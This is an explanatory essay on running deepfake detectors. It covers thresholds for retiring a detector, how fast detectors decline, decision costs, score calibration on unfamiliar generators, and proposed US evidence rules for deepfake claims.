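An operator can work out the retirement threshold from how many false alarms it can tolerate. If at least a share s of flags must be right, and a share π of items are fake, then

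TPR / FPR ≥ (s / (1 − s)) × ((1 − π) / π)

Suppose 1% of the pictures on a site are fake and its moderators can cope if at least one flag in four is right. The share of fakes the detector catches must then be at least 33 times its false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the site should retire the detector when it catches fewer than 33% of new fakes. At the same false positive rate, BitMind's April 2026 detector caught 58% of the fake images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, which would pass this test, and 24% of the fake videos, which would fail it.

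The site should start looking for a replacement well before 33%, perhaps at 45%. It should write down both numbers before it starts using the detector, because people who depend on a tool can usually find a reason to excuse one bad quarter.

### How fast a detector can decline

The results for RINE, one of the detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested on images from X, allow a rough estimate of the speed of decline. If half the images in each half-year were synthetic, RINE's accuracy figures imply that the gap between its true and false positive rates fell from about 48 points in early 2023 to 8 in late 2025. If the gap shrank by a constant proportion over those 2.5 years,

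half-life = 2.5 × ln 2 / ln(48.3 / 8.1) ≈ 0.97 years

At that rate, a detector loses about 16% of its remaining gap every three months, which is a reason to test quarterly.

But two data points can't show the shape of the decline. A straight line through them reaches zero in spring 2026, while the half-life calculation still gives a gap of about 6 points then. RINE could also have lost most of its ability when one popular generator came out.

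The late-2025 figure is also uncertain, because Chrysidis and colleagues balanced real and synthetic images by year, not by half-year. If the true gap in late 2025 was 5 points, the half-life was about nine months, and if the gap was 12 points, it was about fifteen months. RINE's developers published it in 2024, so the estimate describes how well it worked on newer images, not how long it kept working after someone installed it.

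Nor does the figure carry over to other systems. The same calculation for Gemma 3 gives a half-life of about 3.4 years.

### What the errors cost

A false positive often harms one person. NIST notes that universities have wrongly accused students of cheating because of text detectors, and that some researchers therefore report how much a detector catches at a false positive rate as low as 0.01%.

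A missed fake can cost a company millions, as one did at Arup, or decide a lawsuit. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California court threw out a case after the plaintiffs submitted deepfaked video testimony. The speaker was monotone and the mouth didn't match the words. The judge also suspected other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

Fakes also make it easier to deny real footage. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation won politicians more support than apologising or staying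 silent. This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. People now have more reason to doubt video, so false denials may work better against it than they did in the study.

An unreliable detector can help a liar. Suppose a politician's staff run a genuine video through ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one detector will call the video fake, and the staff can publish that result and omit the others. A newsroom can avoid doing the same by accident if it chooses its detectors before it sees any scores.

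### Matching the response to the stakes

An operator can ignore a detector's score, send the item for review, or act on the score at once. Let p be the probability that the item is fake, L the cost of acting against an authentic item, M the cost of missing a fake, and R the cost of a review that is nearly always correct. On average, ignoring the score costs p × M, acting at once costs (1 − p) × L, and review costs about R, so review is cheapest when p is between R/M and 1 − R/L.

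The table applies this to three decisions, with illustrative costs.

| Decision | L | M | R | Ignore below | Act without review above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a social media post | 20 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 95% |
| Penalise a student | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 99.5% |
| Block a large transfer | 50 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 98% |

For the transfer, even a tiny chance of fraud justifies a call-back, so the company should call every time instead of waiting for a flag.

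In the student's case, even a very good detector isn't accurate enough to act on without review. Suppose 30% of essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.6% of the rest. About 98.5% of its flags would be right, which is below the level required.

A review has to bring in new evidence. A second person looking at the same picture adds little when people are correct about 54% of the time. A teacher reviewing a student's essay, for example, could ask to see drafts or discuss the essay with the student.

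### Scores for unfamiliar generators

These rules need a trustworthy value of p. People tend to read a detector's score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the item is fake. A detector is calibrated if that reading is correct. Developers can calibrate a detector by fitting a curve that converts its raw scores into the frequencies of fakes they observe in labelled examples.

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested whether such a curve still works on unfamiliar generators. Biswas fitted the curve on six face-swap programs that one detector handled well, then applied it to 21 generators. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between the score and the actual share of fakes, for four of the 21 generators. BlendFace was one of the six used to fit the curve.

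| Generator | AUC | Error with the original curve | Error with a curve fitted to this generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.943 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| DDIM | 0.766 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT | 0.521 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| PixArt | 0.433 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

The original curve failed where the detector was weak. About 100 labelled frames from a new generator were enough to fit a good replacement, but a new curve doesn't help the detector tell real frames from fake ones. When the AUC is near 0.5, as it was for DiT, an accurate score is nearly the same for every frame and close to the overall share of fakes. An operator who sees scores like these should stop using the detector on that kind of fake.

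Calibration also depends on how common fakes are. In Biswas's main test data, 83% of frames were fake. If a score of 0.9 was correct there, the same evidence on a site where 1% of items are fake would mean only about a 1.8% chance that the item is fake.

Labelled examples of a new generator's output may take time to collect, so Biswas looked for a warning sign that doesn't need them. The entropy of a score s is

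H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The entropy of a detector's score is highest, at 0.69, when the score is 0.5, and falls to 0.06 when the score is 0.99. For one detector, average entropy almost perfectly separated the 14 generators with a calibration error above 0.1 from the other seven, with an AUC of 0.99. For another detector, entropy tracked detection ability much less closely. Differences in average entropy would probably also be harder to see in a stream with few fakes, because the authentic items would dominate the average.

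Once Biswas accounted for how well the detector recognised each generator, the generator's release date had no significant effect on calibration. The detector had an AUC of 0.47 on Wav2Lip, from 2019, and 0.94 on BlendFace, from 2023. A half-life can therefore help schedule tests, but can't replace them.

The study has one author, and all three of its main detectors were trained on face swaps. An earlier version wrongly reported that even labelled examples couldn't correct the scores of weak detectors. Biswas traced the error to how the software sorted tied scores, a problem that could affect other calibration studies too.

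### Evidence in US courts

NIST's advice is mostly about how well a detector works, while courts also have to decide who must prove what. Under the current federal rules, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it authentic. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a stricter procedure for deepfake claims, Rule 901(c), but had not approved it by its May 2026 meeting:

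1. The party challenging the item must present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated at least part of it.
2. If it does, the court admits the item only if the other party shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

Saying that a video might be a deepfake would not be enough, which would limit the liar's dividend. Courts currently disagree about whether it is enough. In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that videos apparently showing child sexual abuse had not been properly authenticated, even though the furniture in them matched the real room. The majority reasoned that deepfakes often borrow real details. A dissenting judge objected that anyone could now block a video by claiming it was a deepfake. An Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video because the defendant had no evidence that it was fake, though he had been free to tell the jury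 it was.

A federal court in Virginia accepted a disputed recording because a witness recognised the speaker's voice. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, thinks this standard is too low, since deepfakes can fool people who know a voice well.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, would probably cover a detector's result if a party offered it without an expert. The draft that Bexis (2025) reproduces would require such evidence to meet Rule 702, the reliability standard for expert testimony. The Justice Department considers the existing rules adequate. A federal defender in Idaho replied that Rule 702 may not apply when no expert testifies.

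In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent Rule 707 back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee planned a small conference on the rule for the autumn.

Neither draft says how recent a detector's tests must be. A judge could ask whether those tests included generators available when the disputed item appeared. A score such as "86% likely to be fake" also needs an explanation of what else could have caused it, such as compression.

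The law professor Ed Cheng argues that no new rule is needed. He thinks jurors will learn to distrust video in general and rely on whoever presents it. Capra answers that deepfakes could fool many jurors before that happens.

The forensic examiner Lars Daniel recommends checking the phone or computer a file came from, not just the file. A genuine photograph sits among thousands of others with consistent dates, file numbers and system records, while a forged message may have no matching entry in the phone's database or backups. This evidence doesn't depend on how realistic the picture is, though somebody could still use the phone to photograph a fake on a monitor.

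### Checks that fail together

NIST suggests using several layers of protection, or defence in depth, for high-risk uses such as election security. But layers can share a weakness. If three detectors each miss 20% of fakes and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of fakes. If one new generator makes a tenth of the fakes and all three detectors miss its output, at least 10% get through. All six systems that Chrysidis and colleagues tested, both specialised and general-purpose, got worse over the same period. Watermarks and signed records can also fail together, since a forger who uses an unmarked model avoids both.

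Combining different detectors still helps cover each one's blind spots. Miyachi and Uys tested the four networks in BitMind's image detector separately on 31 kinds of fakes. One network, DINOv3, had an AUC of only 0.211 on face swaps from FaceForensics++, where two others scored about 0.95. Another, ConvNeXt-L, scored 0.586 on a collection where DINOv3 scored 0.992. The combined detector scored at least 0.85 on every kind. But on a set of shrunken face-swap images, it scored 0.73 while ConvNeXt-L alone scored 0.83, because averaging in the weaker networks lowered the combined score.

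A better answer to the objection is to combine checks that depend on different things. A generator that can fool every detector still doesn't give a forger a news agency's signing key or the real finance chief's phone. For each pair of checks, a planner can ask what single event would defeat both. For example, a stolen phone would defeat both a call-back and a code sent by text message.

Extra layers also add false alarms if any single layer can reject an item. If it is impractical to run the slower, more durable check on every item, the operator can use a detector to decide which items to check first, and pick some others at random to see what the detector misses.
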